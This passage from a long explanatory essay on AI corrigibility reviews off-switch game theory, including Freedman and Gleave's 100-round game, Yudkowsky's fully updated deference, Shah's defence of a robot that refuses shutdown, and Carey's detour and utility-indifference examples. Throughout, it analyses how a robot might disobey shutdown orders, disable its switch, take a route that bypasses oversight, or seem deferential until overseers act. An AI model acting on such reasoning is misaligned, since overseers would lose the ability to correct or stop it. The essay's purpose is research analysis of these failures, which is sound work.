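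Giving the robot less information can have the same effect. In another of their examples, a robot offers to fix all the bugs in a program written by a novice or an expert. Fixing few, some or many bugs is worth 2, 3 or 4 to a novice and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert, and all six cases are equally likely. A robot that can tell the three amounts apart asks unless there are many bugs, and gets an average payoff of 11/6. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it does best to go ahead in both cases and ask only when there are few. Its average payoff falls to 5/3, and it asks in one third of cases instead of two thirds.

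If both players choose the best pair of policies, giving either one more information never lowers their payoff. But if the human ignores what the robot's decision to ask reveals, giving the human more information can lower the payoff, which could give the robot a reason to withhold it.

A few extra messages can reduce deference too. In one game where the robot can make three different observations, it always waits if it can send no messages. With two messages available, it can use them to distinguish two rare observations and act without asking on the common one, so that it hardly ever waits. With three, it can report everything and always wait again. (With the published payoffs, always waiting does equally well when there are two messages, but raising one payoff slightly breaks the tie in favour of acting.)

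These examples prove that such reversals are possible, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they occur. Adding a second robot can produce other reversals. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, found cases where a robot becomes more inclined to act under supervision as the human becomes less rational.

### A hundred rounds

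All these games end after one decision, so a robot that shuts down gives up only the action it proposed. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxes the original game's assumptions that there is only one round, that the human is rational, and that feedback carries no penalty. In this version, the human can tell the robot to shut down, but the robot decides whether to comply.

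The game lasts 100 rounds. In each round, the robot can take action a, which is worth −1, or action b, which is worth 1, or it can sit out the round without shutting down. Suppose it proposes a in the first round and the human tells it to shut off. The robot correctly infers that a is not worth doing, but it has learned nothing about b, and 99 rounds remain.

If the robot thinks b is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, it can stay on, propose b in the next round, and take b from then on if the human approves. If the human rejects b, the robot can do nothing in the remaining rounds and lose nothing. Staying on therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × 99 = 49.5, whereas shutting down is worth 0. The robot stays on as long as it assigns b any nonzero probability of being good. It therefore disobeys a direct instruction to shut down, even though its prior is correct and the human is rational.

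The problem is that the human can reject a proposal only by saying "off", which has to mean both "don't do that" and "stop for good". Freedman and Gleave fix this by adding a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal but lets the robot continue. A rational human who knows that b is worth 1 will now say "wait" when the robot proposes a. If the human says "off" instead, the robot can infer that b isn't worth doing either, so it has no reason to stay on.

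This inference holds only if the human never says "off" by mistake. Freedman and Gleave's example is a person who wrongly shuts the robot off 10% of the time when its plan is good. Suppose the same error rate applies to the choice between "wait" and "off". After an "off", the probability that b is good falls from 50% to 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 9%. With 99 rounds left, staying on to ask about b is still worth about 9, if the next answer is correct. In the one-round game, a robot still defers if the human's error rate is low enough. Here it stops deferring at any error rate above zero, because asking another question carries no penalty and could bring many rounds of benefit.

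People are also likely to make more errors when the robot proposes a plan for many rounds at once. Such a plan can specify what the robot will do after each possible reply, and Freedman and Gleave expect people to judge it less reliably than a single action. Suppose each step adds an independent 1% chance that Alice misjudges the whole plan, while the possible gains and losses stay the same. The less confident version of Rob, the hotel-booking assistant, stops asking at an error rate of 31%, so he will act without asking on any plan of 37 steps or more. The more confident Rob, whose limit is 1.2%, will ask only about plans with a single step.

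Freedman and Gleave suggest that the human should approve only plans in which the robot asks before each small action. Such a plan is easy to recognise, and if the actions are simple enough, the human can judge them accurately. A reader of the post objected that small actions aren't always easy to judge, because someone asked to approve the individual bits a robot sends over the internet would not know what they were approving.

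### What a question costs

Asking before every small action also takes a lot of time, because the human has to stop, listen and think while the robot waits. If each question lowers utility by c, a robot deciding whether to act asks only when its incentive to defer, Δ, is greater than c.

With a human who never errs, Δ is 8 for the less confident Rob and 0.5 for the confident one. If a question lowers Alice's utility by 1, the confident Rob books without asking, although he still thinks there is a 10% chance that she won't like the hotel. However small this loss is, a sufficiently confident robot won't ask, because Δ shrinks towards zero as confidence grows. But if the confident Rob had to make the same booking a hundred times, one answer would be worth up to 50, so he would ask once and then stop asking.

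A penalty for asking questions can also make a robot more willing to shut down. In the 100-round game with a 10% error rate, the robot stayed on because asking about b was worth about 9. If the penalty for each question were larger than that, the robot would obey the first "off".

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) combines costly questions with private information on both sides. A warehouse robot proposes a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf bracket is failing, but the operator can't see this. To this operator, the grab is worth 430 if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is failing. The operator puts the chance of a failing bracket at 30%, so the grab looks worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

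If the operator infers nothing from the robot's question, the operator will approve the grab. Asking would cost 100 and change nothing, so the robot goes ahead without asking, and the stack will probably fall. The 30% prior was correct, but the operator had no way to know that this was one of the bad cases.

The outcome changes if the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, because the question is then a warning. The robot doesn't know whether the operator is cautious or would want the grab even with a failing bracket. Asking is worthwhile if the probability it assigns to the operator being cautious is above 100/840, or about 12%. In Tong's example that probability is 50%, so the robot should ask.

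Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn from the damage, because a failing bracket makes the robot topple the stack or drop the item 90% of the time and a sound bracket never does. The robot can also give up some payoff to ask a question that the operator ignores at first but treats as a warning from the next round on. If each round's payoff counts for 90% as much as the previous round's, always asking about hazards beats never asking when the operator has more than about a 13% chance of being cautious.

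Part of the harm occurs because Tong's robot can only act or ask. If it could also switch itself off, as in the original game, it would prefer that to the dangerous grab unless the other kind of operator valued the grab at more than 840. The example is therefore better evidence about when a robot will ask than about how much damage it will do.

### Degrees of corrigibility

People may prefer a robot that doesn't always ask before acting. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household assistant that asks whether to shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It is corrigible but practically useless. An assistant that asks only when unsure, and still shuts down when told to, would be more useful, but it fails the off-switch game's standard every time it acts without asking.

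Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. In their examples, a robot that fails the strict test usually pauses, seeks more information or does something fairly cautious, and is unlikely to carry out the proposal the human has just rejected. The robot with 99 rounds left disobeys the shutdown instruction, but it doesn't take action a. They conclude that corrigibility may "fail gracefully" and call for research on which near-corrigible behaviour is safe enough.

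*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives one way to quantify this. The robot gets separate rewards for waiting, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible effects, with weights large enough that its task can't outweigh them. It therefore waits whatever each player knows, even in the file-deletion game. If the robot learns these rewards imperfectly and plans imperfectly, the probability that it fails to wait, lies or has an irreversible effect in a single round is at most Cε, where ε combines the two kinds of error and C shrinks as the gaps between the weights grow. The bound limits how often the robot fails, whereas Freedman and Gleave are more concerned with how bad a failure is. It also comes from rewarding the robot for waiting, so it doesn't show that uncertainty about objectives produces near-corrigible behaviour.

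The reader who objected to small actions also thought the post focused on the wrong assumption. In this reader's view, human irrationality does little harm if the robot knows exactly what form the irrationality takes, and the serious failures come from a wrong human model or a prior that leaves out what the person wants. In a comment on the post, Gleave shares the worry about wrong models and prefers a robot that asks only when it is uncertain, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated.

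The 100-round game supports the reader's view. A robot that stays on to ask about b risks little, because the human can still reject b. But a robot whose prior makes it certain that b is worth 1, when b is actually worth −1, has no reason to ask and treats every objection as an error. If it takes b in all 99 remaining rounds, the human loses 99.

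## Deference after learning, and whether a prior is easier to specify than an objective

A robot in an assistance game has a reason to leave its off switch alone because it is uncertain about the human objective, but it becomes less uncertain as it watches people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a co-author of *Corrigibility*, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. A robot is fully updated once it has learned all it can about the objective from the available evidence. Yudkowsky argues that such a robot has no further reason to defer, and that a robot able to foresee this will stop deferring much earlier.

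### Three objectives and a missing option

Suppose a robot must decide how to use a large tract of land. It considers three objectives equally likely: people want homes, farmland or woodland there. Each use is worth 100 if it is the one people want and 0 otherwise. People know what they want but are less capable than the robot, so they would get only 60 if they developed the land themselves.

If the robot had to choose at once, it would do best to shut down, because leaving the land to people is worth 60, while a guess or a three-way split is worth 33 on average. If people run for the switch after the robot has started on homes, it should conclude that they don't want homes. A guess between farmland and woodland is then worth 50, which is still less than the 60 from shutting down.

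This argument works even if people aren't very capable. With n equally likely objectives that have nothing in common, a guess is worth 100/n, so the robot prefers to shut down whenever people can get more than that. The blogger Scott Alexander, who uses paperclips and staples to illustrate the problem in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), points out that a real robot might be choosing among a million possible objectives.

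Yudkowsky's objection is that the robot has another option. It can disable the switch, keep watching people until it knows what they want, and then carry out the right plan. Suppose the watching costs 2. After people run for the switch, the robot's options are:

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Carry on with homes | 0 |
| Switch to farmland or to woodland | 50 |
| Plant half of each | 50 |
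| Shut down and leave the land to people | 60 |
| Stay on, keep watching, then carry out the right plan | 98 |

The last option doesn't require perfect learning. If the robot expects to identify the right plan with probability q, staying on is worth 100q − 2, which beats shutting down when q is above 62%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed a version of this. In their conclusion, they write that an important limitation of the off-switch game is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective. If the robot had other sources, they write, it might disable its switch, learn from those sources, and then decide whether to act.

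Rob's hotel booking shows when this would be worthwhile. His prior runs from −40 to 60, which gives an expected gain of 18 and an expected loss of 8. If Alice never errs, no other source can beat asking her. If she errs 5% of the time, asking is worth 16.7. Now suppose Rob can read her emails, which correctly show whether she would like the hotel 97% of the time. Relying on them alone is worth 0.97 × 18 − 0.03 × 8 = 17.2, so they are a better guide than Alice. If Rob can use both and the emails favour the hotel, he stops asking her once her error rate exceeds 1.4%, compared with 31% without the emails. Her error rate is 5%, so he books without asking. *The Veto Variable* concludes that deference depends on where the robot can get its information as well as on how well calibrated it is.

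### Why foresight matters

On its first day, the land-use robot has no idea which of the three plans people want. In the off-switch game, that much uncertainty would give it a strong incentive to defer. Here, though, shutting down is worth 60 and staying on is worth 98, so it already has a reason to protect itself. Its incentive to defer depends on how uncertain it expects to be when it acts, and it expects to be nearly certain by then.

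Such a robot could look very cooperative. It would ask questions, watch closely and delay irreversible actions, since an early mistake would lower its own expected payoff. Its overseers could easily take this for deference, and they would discover their error only when they tried to switch it off.

How strongly the robot resists being switched off depends on what people would do afterward. If they restarted it unchanged a week later, it might lose 1 of its expected 98 and so have little reason to resist. It would lose far more if they scrapped it or gave it a different prior. Yudkowsky expects it to resist a new prior in particular. It would judge the new prior by the objective it expects to learn from the old one, just as a robot with a fixed objective judges any replacement by the objective it already has.

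Freedman and Gleave's 100-round game had a similar structure, since the robot ignored "off" to learn about its other action. But that robot still put each proposal to the human. Yudkowsky's robot learns by watching, so it doesn't need anyone's approval for its final plan.

### Trying to keep the robot uncertain

Yudkowsky considers several ways to build a robot that doesn't expect to learn, and argues that each also removes the robot's reason to defer.

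The robot might believe that people's behaviour has nothing to do with the true objective. It then can't learn by watching them, but it also expects them to choose the right plan only a third of the time, so leaving the land to them is worth 20, less than the robot's own guess. Alternatively, people might build a mixed development worth 60 under all three objectives, regardless of which objective they hold. Watching them would then reveal nothing about their objective. But a more capable robot could probably build a better one, worth perhaps 70, so it would still have no reason to leave the land to them.

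The evidence might also run out, leaving the robot with probabilities that will never change. It then acts as though its objective were the average of the possible objectives, weighted by those probabilities. Russell (2022) agrees in *If We Succeed* that uncertainty about objectives reduces to a single average objective when nothing can resolve it. He adds that the reduction fails only when the machine can still acquire evidence, so his case for uncertainty depends on the machine having more to learn.

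In his interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell gave two reasons why there might always be more to learn about what people want. People's preferences can change, so their behaviour goes on being informative. People also have to spend time and mental effort working out what they want, so even the best pair of policies may never identify the objective completely. These are good reasons for a robot to keep learning from people, but not for it to leave the off switch connected, since it can follow their changing preferences just as well without one.

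### When the robot is right to refuse

The main reply to Yudkowsky is that the robot's refusal need not be a failure. If the true objective is one of the three and the robot's model of human behaviour is right, then its estimates of 98 and 60 are correct, and people who switch it off lose 38 by their own standards. A robot that stops them is serving their objective, as it is meant to in an assistance game.

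Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, grants that such a robot wouldn't let people turn it off and thinks this is fine. He argues that an angry toddler may wish its parents were dead, but parents who cared only about the toddler's interests would not kill themselves. The comparison is persuasive because everyone already knows that parents understand a toddler's interests better than the toddler does, but when someone tries to switch off a robot, whether the robot understands that person's interests better is the point in dispute. Parents also answer to relatives, teachers and courts, whereas a robot that has disabled its switch may answer to nobody.

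Shah adds that a robot with a correct model would take its time. If it had a billion years to benefit people, taking a thousand years to learn a single fact would use a millionth of the total. That would be worthwhile if the fact had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the outcome. So such a robot is unlikely to settle on a bad objective through haste. But this also depends on the prior, because a robot whose prior rules out the truth expects little benefit from learning more.

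Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in a footnote that even a robot that knows the human's utility function exactly may lack a key fact about the world and choose a course that the human knows to be disastrous. The land-use robot, for example, might correctly learn that people want homes but not know that the site floods every spring. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that designers wouldn't need an off switch if they had set up the inference correctly and it had really removed the uncertainty. That fits the footnote only if "uncertainty" covers the state of the world as well as people's wishes.

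### When the model is wrong

Now suppose the land is a burial ground and people want it left alone, an objective that isn't in the robot's set. All three of its plans are worth −1,000 to them. Whichever plan it starts, people try to switch it off. The robot attributes some of this to human error, settles on the plan that fits their behaviour least badly, and expects a payoff of 98. Alexander gives a more extreme example, in which a robot wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People tell it to let them shut it down, since it can't be sure which colour they like. It asks them, they say red, and it goes ahead with red paperclips.

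Russell, whose responses Alexander published along with Yudkowsky's, says that this misunderstands the proposal, because the robot in the example could be certain of a terrible objective only if its designer had given every better one a probability of zero. He is right that the fault lies in the designer's prior, but one of the main reasons to want an off switch is that the designer may have made such a mistake. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this point in a forum discussion of Russell's reply. He wrote that many people working on corrigibility expect to get the prior wrong and hope for a safeguard that would still work when they do.

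The designer can calculate how confident they must be in the robot's model to do without that safeguard. If p is the probability that the model is right, a robot that refuses to shut down has an expected value of 98p − 1,000(1 − p), while one that always obeys is worth 60 if people switch it off. The designer should therefore prefer the obedient robot unless p is above about 96.5%. The robot can't reach this conclusion itself, because it assigns zero probability to the case in which its plans are worth −1,000.

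Perhaps the designer could pass this doubt on to the robot by having it assign a 10% probability to none of its objectives being right, in which case any plan of its own is worth −1,000. If the robot can't learn any more, staying on is worth 0.9 × 98 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −11.8, so it shuts down. But if it expects to find out whether its objectives are wrong, it can stay on until it does, and leave the land to people if none is right. That is worth about 94, so it disables the switch. It would shut down only if it believed that its learning would miss the error even after taking into account people's attempts to stop it. Yudkowsky considers it an unsolved problem to build a robot that can coherently believe this about itself.

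Including the true objective in the prior isn't always enough either. Suppose people ask the robot to leave the land alone, and everything they say and do fits two explanations equally well: they value the burial ground, or they dislike change and would be glad of the homes once they had them. A robot that starts with a probability of 3% on the burial ground ends with 3%. It builds, because it calculates the expected value of building as 0.97 × 98 − 0.03 × 1,000 = 65. If the right probability was 30%, the expected value was −231. So when the evidence can't separate the possible objectives, the reply works only if the designer also gave them the right prior probabilities.

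This is close to what Yudkowsky told Russell. A robot stops gathering evidence when it no longer expects more evidence to be worth gathering, and it may still be uncertain at that point. He worries that, under any rule anyone knows how to write, the average of the objectives it still considers possible will be far from what people value.

Alexander and Russell also disagree about small errors. Alexander thinks a robot would refuse to shut down even if the objective it ended up with differed from the true one by 0.1%. Russell replies that people who get 99.9% of the value they could have had are still much better off than they would be on their own. He assumes that a 0.1% error in the objective loses only 0.1% of the value, but the loss can be far larger. For example, an objective might include 999 of the 1,000 things that matter to people in a sealed building but leave out oxygen, and the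 best plan under that objective could kill them.

Russell also argues that the robot would ask before choosing Yudkowsky's extra option, "do nothing, keep observing". He applies the off-switch result to this action too, so the robot has a reason to ask unless the action is guaranteed to be harmless, in which case nobody needs to object.

But Yudkowsky's option includes what the robot does after observing, so we can apply the land example to the whole plan of observing and then acting. Compared with shutting down, the plan gains 38 if the robot eventually reaches the right conclusion and loses 62 if it doesn't. If the robot expects to be right 95% of the time, the expected gain G is 36.1 and the expected loss L is 3.1. The threshold L/(G + L) is then about 8%, and the robot will ask people only if they err less often than that. At 99%, the threshold falls to about 1.6%, and if the robot is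 sure that it will be right, it won't ask people who have any chance of erring. So Russell is correct that a robot with some doubt about its eventual conclusion has a reason to ask, but the reason weakens as the robot becomes more confident that it will learn correctly. The reason also depends on people being able to tell in advance whether the robot will reach the right conclusion.

### Writing a rule instead of an answer

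If deference after learning depends on the prior, the designer gains something only if a good prior is easier to write than a good objective. Alexander thinks the assistance game frees designers from having to write down people's preferences correctly the first time, but still requires them to get the rules for inferring those preferences right the first time.

Russell answers that the same complaint would apply to all of computer science. A programmer can write an algorithm for square roots and prove it correct, even though nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number.

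Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning everything people value is almost certainly much simpler than a full description of what they value, in the sense that a shorter program could express it. But he doesn't think anyone knows such a rule. If someone states one in English, he says, either it will be too vague to mean anything or "I'll be able to show how it kills you". He also points out that a perfect rule would produce a robot that never needs correcting, which is different from a robot that accepts correction. If the designer left out one line of the rule, the robot wouldn't let them add it later.

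The square-root analogy supports Russell's claim that a procedure can be far easier to write than its result. It is weaker support for the idea that designers could prove the procedure correct, because programmers computing a square root have an agreed definition to work from and can check the answer by squaring it. Designers who want to infer human preferences have no agreed definition and no comparable check.

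Neth writes that a correct prior is presumably as hard to specify as a correct reward function, so once people's answers can mislead, the off-switch game doesn't free designers from the problem it was meant to solve. He doesn't argue for the comparison at length, but Yudkowsky's point about simplicity doesn't refute it, because a short rule may be very hard to find, just as a safe's combination is short but hard to guess.

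Counting information gives a more exact comparison. If there are 1,024 possible objectives, the designer has to supply 10 bits of information to pick out the right one. With an even prior, the designer supplies none of them, because the robot can get all 10 from people. The robot needs ten yes-or-no answers if each is correct and halves the number of possibilities, and at least about 14 if 5% of the answers are wrong at random.

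This does save the designer work, and it saves more as the number of objectives grows. But it helps only with differences that show up in people's answers. More answers wouldn't help the robot decide whether people value the burial ground or merely dislike change. The designer also still has to supply the human model that the robot uses to interpret answers.

In theory, it is easy to write a prior that includes almost every objective. The Solomonoff prior, a standard construction in the theory of computation, covers every objective that a program can compute and halves an objective's weight for each extra bit in its shortest program. An objective that needs 1,000 more bits than another starts at odds of one to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ against it, but about 1,400 well-chosen answers could overcome those odds, even with the 5% error rate.

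This very broad prior removes one way of going wrong, but no computer can calculate it exactly. It also doesn't supply a human model, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that a preference for simple explanations won't supply one either. Finally, a robot that gives the harmful case such a tiny weight has almost no incentive to ask before acting, so the designer would have to keep it from acting until it had heard enough answers.

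### Telling mistakes from wishes

Christiano thinks most of the difficulty lies in the human model. To show this, he imagines a designer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The designer only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem and considers it wide open.

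His argument starts from the hope that AI systems will make better decisions than people do. A perfectly accurate model of a person lets a robot imitate that person, but to improve on the person's decisions, the robot has to discard their mistakes and keep everything else. Its model of those mistakes therefore determines what it does differently. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof shows why AI researchers can't choose this model by their usual standard, predictive accuracy.

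A simple account of human errors can be good enough for narrow tasks, such as Christiano's example of driving from one point to another. He doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company, where decisions have many kinds of consequences. He also doubts that describing how people fall short of their goals is any easier than describing human behaviour completely. If it is no easier, little would remain of the saving that Yudkowsky thinks possible.

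In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Stuart Armstrong reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that the robot needs a joint prior, which gives probabilities to combinations of what people want and how they behave. Saying that people are biased and have an imperfect impression of their own objectives is much too vague to program, so the designer has to specify which biases they have and how their impression is imperfect. The designer even has to define what counts as the same person, so that the robot can't satisfy its objective by operating on someone's brain.

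In Christiano's account of a conversation between them, Russell is more hopeful. He accepts that goal inference may be hard in the limit, but thinks cognitive science may keep up with AI, so that designers always have a prior good enough for the systems they are building. Christiano finds this mostly plausible if the approach only has to last briefly, or if AI systems do much of the cognitive science. In his essay on goal inference, he suggests that cognitive scientists are more likely to reply that the question wasn't well defined.

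Russell's own *If We Succeed* is more cautious than the view Christiano reports. It lists how to formulate a machine's initial uncertainty about human preferences as a key open question, and it makes no forecast about how fast cognitive science will progress. It does say that machines must account for how people actually think. A machine that assumed perfect rationality might conclude that someone who lost a game of chess wanted to lose. People also organise their lives as layers of commitments, from writing an essay down to pressing a key, and a machine probably needs to understand those layers to interpret any single action.

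Russell said on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that everything people have written, filmed or broadcast records human behaviour and so contains information about human preferences. This suggests that designers could learn much of the prior from data, as Laidlaw and colleagues did for houses in Minecraft. But it doesn't answer Christiano's objection, because his imaginary designer already has a complete record of behaviour and still can't tell which parts of it are mistakes.

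### A solution or a statement of the problem

Some researchers who like assistance games don't see them as a way to build safe systems. Shah compares them to poetry written in mathematics, because they describe what people want from an AI system but not how to build one. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are "first and foremost" a tool for analysis. He said that building current systems as solutions to assistance games wouldn't meaningfully reduce the risk of a catastrophe, because methods for tracking uncertainty aren't yet good enough for systems powerful enough to cause one. He concludes that researchers should invest heavily in estimating uncertainty, especially about what people value.

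Part of the difficulty is computational. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a proof by Fern and colleagues that, in an early model of assistance with a hidden goal, choosing the best action is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable effect. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and computer scientists don't expect to find efficient general methods for solving them, so a designer with a perfect prior would still have to approximate the best action.

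Shah has a more basic doubt about whether designers could put the prior into a modern system at all. Developers train a neural network by searching for a program that does well on some measure. They can check how the program behaves on the inputs they try, but they don't choose how it reasons, so they can't simply make it keep probabilities over human objectives. Yudkowsky makes the same complaint using a deliberately silly goal. He says nobody knows how to tell a trained system to make staples if snow is purple and paperclips otherwise, so that it looks, finds that snow is white, and makes paperclips.

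Russell replied to Alexander that this is true only of systems based on deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people can program. In *If We Succeed*, he predicted that AI would probably move back towards such systems within a decade. By late 2026, the most capable systems were still large trained networks, so his prediction doesn't yet support the case for building assistance games directly.

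The framework has been more productive as a way of stating problems. Benavoli and colleagues use it to express the shutdown problem. They assign each of the robot's possible acts a variable that is 1 if the robot shuts down and 0 if it doesn't. Blocking a shutdown means setting the variable to 0 against instructions, and causing one means setting it to 1. This lets them state precisely that blocking must be worse than some other option whenever the instruction is to shut down. *The Oversight Game* treats assistance games as a model of what people want and adds the separate question of when a robot should use the limited time people have for overseeing it.

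Stating a result formally can also make its weak points easier to see. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could see that their result relied on a single source of information because they had to write that assumption into the game. This benefit is more modest than that of having a robot that defers, but it doesn't depend on anyone having the right prior.

### Evidence that could decide between the positions

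These views make different predictions, although few of them are precise:

| Position | What it predicts | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: a simple rule may exist, but nobody knows one | Every rule proposed so far leads somewhere people would reject | Specific rules keep failing when researchers work out their consequences |
| Christiano: inference stays hard with unlimited data | Systems get better at predicting people without getting better at identifying their mistakes | Near-perfect predictors still infer objectives that people reject on reflection |
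| Russell, as Christiano reports him: cognitive science may keep pace | Models of human error stay good enough for each new generation of AI | Inferred objectives hold up as more capable systems pursue them |
| Neth: a prior is as hard to specify as an objective | Designers make equally serious errors with both | Similar results when the same designers try both methods on the same tasks |
| Hadfield-Menell: the game is a tool for analysis | The game reveals failures before anyone builds the system | Failures found on paper later appear in working systems |

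The Minecraft experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues count against Neth's view in one narrow setting. The players each wanted a different house, so no single objective could have served them all, but a prior learned from other people's houses worked fairly well. The results also fit Christiano's view, since he expects inference to succeed in narrow tasks where people's errors are simple. An experiment that could distinguish Christiano's view from Russell's would need a task more like planning a city, and a way to find out afterwards whether people endorsed what the robot had inferred.

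Shah isn't sure how accurate the human model needs to be. He suspects that a slightly wrong model could lead to a slightly wrong objective that is still catastrophic, and he thinks the lack of a working off switch is one reason there is so little room for error. But he doubts that a small mistake would produce an objective that permits murder, given how much evidence there is that people don't want to be murdered. The worst-case proofs of Skalse and Abate and the milder experimental results of Hong and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

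## Keeping a working off switch when the robot's model is wrong

A designer who expects to make mistakes wants an off switch that works despite them. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey (2017) uses a series of small games to examine whether a robot with a mistake in its reward function would leave people a working off switch.

### A robot with the wrong sign

In the simplest game, the robot chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to the human, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The human recommends an action. The robot assumes the human picks the best action at least 99% of the time and otherwise picks at random. It uses the recommendation to update its probabilities for θ, then takes the action with the higher expected reward.

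The programmers typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign in one robot out of ten, so that robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, true reward | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, according to the faulty robot | 2 | 54 |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |

If the faulty robot assigns probability p to θ = 1, it values the risky action at 2 + 52p. This is at least 2 for every p, so the robot always takes the risky action. The human's advice can't change p, because the faulty formula makes the risky action best for both values of θ, and advice to play safe is therefore equally unlikely in both cases. The robot treats such advice as a slip.

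In 5% of games, a faulty robot meets a human whose θ is 1, and the human loses 50. This lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of games can't make up for the loss. Even with the best possible advice, the game's expected value is −1.05, and the human would do better without the robot.

Carey then adds an off switch. After the robot starts the risky course, the human can order it to shut down, for a payoff of 0, and the robot decides whether to obey. A working robot infers from the order that θ is 1, so it obeys. The faulty robot compares 0 with 2 + 52p and continues, so the game is still worth −1.05.

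This robot has the correct prior over θ and is trying to maximise the human's reward. But its formula for turning θ into a reward is wrong, so its hypothesis set leaves out the true objective, which makes the risky action worth −50. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes the robot's probabilities are correct.

Carey notes that a bad prior could cause the same failure. In the game, this happens if the robot has the right formula but starts with a probability below about one in 10,000 that θ is 1. After one piece of advice to play safe, that probability is still under 1/52, the level at which the two actions are worth the same, so the robot takes the risk.

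One remedy within the assistance game is to make the robot uncertain about whether its model is correct. If the faulty robot gave a 10% probability to having the wrong sign, advice to play safe would raise the probability of the −50 outcome from 5% to 91%, and the robot would follow the advice. Even a 1% probability would be enough. But the programmers would have to think of the sign error to include it, and then they could simply check the sign. Carey argues that a robot would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is far too much to compute. Designers will therefore have to approximate, and their approximations can also contain bugs.

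### Carey's repairs

The simplest repair, which Carey uses, is to hard-code the robot to shut down whenever the human orders it to and let it maximise expected reward the rest of the time. The human can always advise the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky action anyway. Nine robots in ten then earn 1 and the faulty ones earn 0, for an expected value of 0.9. A human who also uses what they know about θ, and lets the risky action go ahead when it is worth 2, can raise this to 1.45, which is 2.5 more than the same human could get without the override.

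This works only if the robot can't avoid the switch. Carey's next game has a detour that leads to the same risky action but bypasses the point where the human can stop it. The faulty robot takes the detour because, although it doesn't expect the human to object, the human might press the switch by accident. If the human picks one of four actions at random 1% of the time, the chance of an accidental press is 0.25%. The robot values the risky action at 28, so by its own estimate the detour gains it only 0.07. The human still loses 50 whenever θ is 1, and the game is worth −1.05 again.

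A designer could reward the robot for shutting down. Carey sets the reward at 100, well above the 54 that the faulty robot could expect at best. The faulty robot now shuts down, but so do all the working ones, and the human gets 0. A smaller reward wouldn't solve this. Working robots prefer any reward above 2 to doing their job, but a reward below 2 wouldn't make the faulty robot shut down, because it expects at least 2 from the risky action.

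Utility indifference gives the robot a reward equal to what it would expect from continuing. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very intelligent AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, so Armstrong wants to remove its reason to do so.

In Carey's first version, the robot's reward for shutting down equals the reward it expects once it has reached the switch. If the detour lowers the robot's reward by 0.01, the robot goes to the switch, where the human can stop it, and the game is worth 0.9 as before. If the detour raises the reward by 0.01, perhaps because the robot can reuse the switch's parts or computing power, the robot takes the detour and the human can't get more than −1.05. So a change of 0.02 in one of the robot's rewards determines whether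 people are better off with the robot. Carey adds that the detour could also represent a robot removing its own shutdown mechanism.

Carey's other version matches the reward to what the robot could get by avoiding shutdown, including any gain from the detour. The robot then has no reason to prefer the detour, but its best options are always tied, and nothing determines which it takes. Having the human break ties would defeat the purpose of giving the robot autonomy, because there would be a tie wherever the robot could shut down, and the human would end up making all of those decisions. He leaves this problem unsolved.

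He matches the failures to conditions for shutdown set out by Soares and colleagues:

| Design | Most the human can expect | Condition it violates |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey | −1.05 | Shut down when someone presses the button |
| Hard-coded shutdown with a detour | −1.05 | Don't prevent the press; build only sub-agents that also obey shutdown orders |
| Reward of 100 for shutting down | 0 | Don't press your own button |
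| Indifference, with a detour that gains 0.01 | −1.05 | The same two as the hard-coded robot with a detour |

A later design in the same tradition does better, under stronger assumptions. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) argues that its agent meets six requirements, including that any successor it builds will also shut down. The argument relies on three formal conditions, physical precautions in building the agent, and an ordinary reward that contains no incentive to interfere with the button. The designer still has to get that part of the reward right, though it is far less than all of it.

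### A trial period that misses the error

Carey also gives a counterexample to Milli and colleagues' test, which has a robot obey for a trial period and then act on its own judgement only if its model fits the orders it received. The robot in his counterexample can't tell two actions apart.

An assistant that manages files might record both archiving and deleting as "remove". Its user always archives. During the trial, the assistant correctly predicts a removal every time, so its model looks perfect. When it takes over, it carries out "remove" by deleting, and continues to do so for as long as it runs. Similarly, a robot that doesn't distinguish shutting down from a worse action could pass the trial and then ignore shutdown orders permanently.

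The example is most convincing if the user does the archiving during the trial. If the assistant carries out the orders, as in the test Milli and colleagues proposed, it will delete a file the first time it is told to archive one, and an attentive user may notice. The assistant's own check will still detect no error, because it compares the orders with a model that has no separate entry for archiving. More generally, Carey argues that a robot protected against some errors in its model remains incorrigible with respect to the others.

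### Resting the switch on a small part

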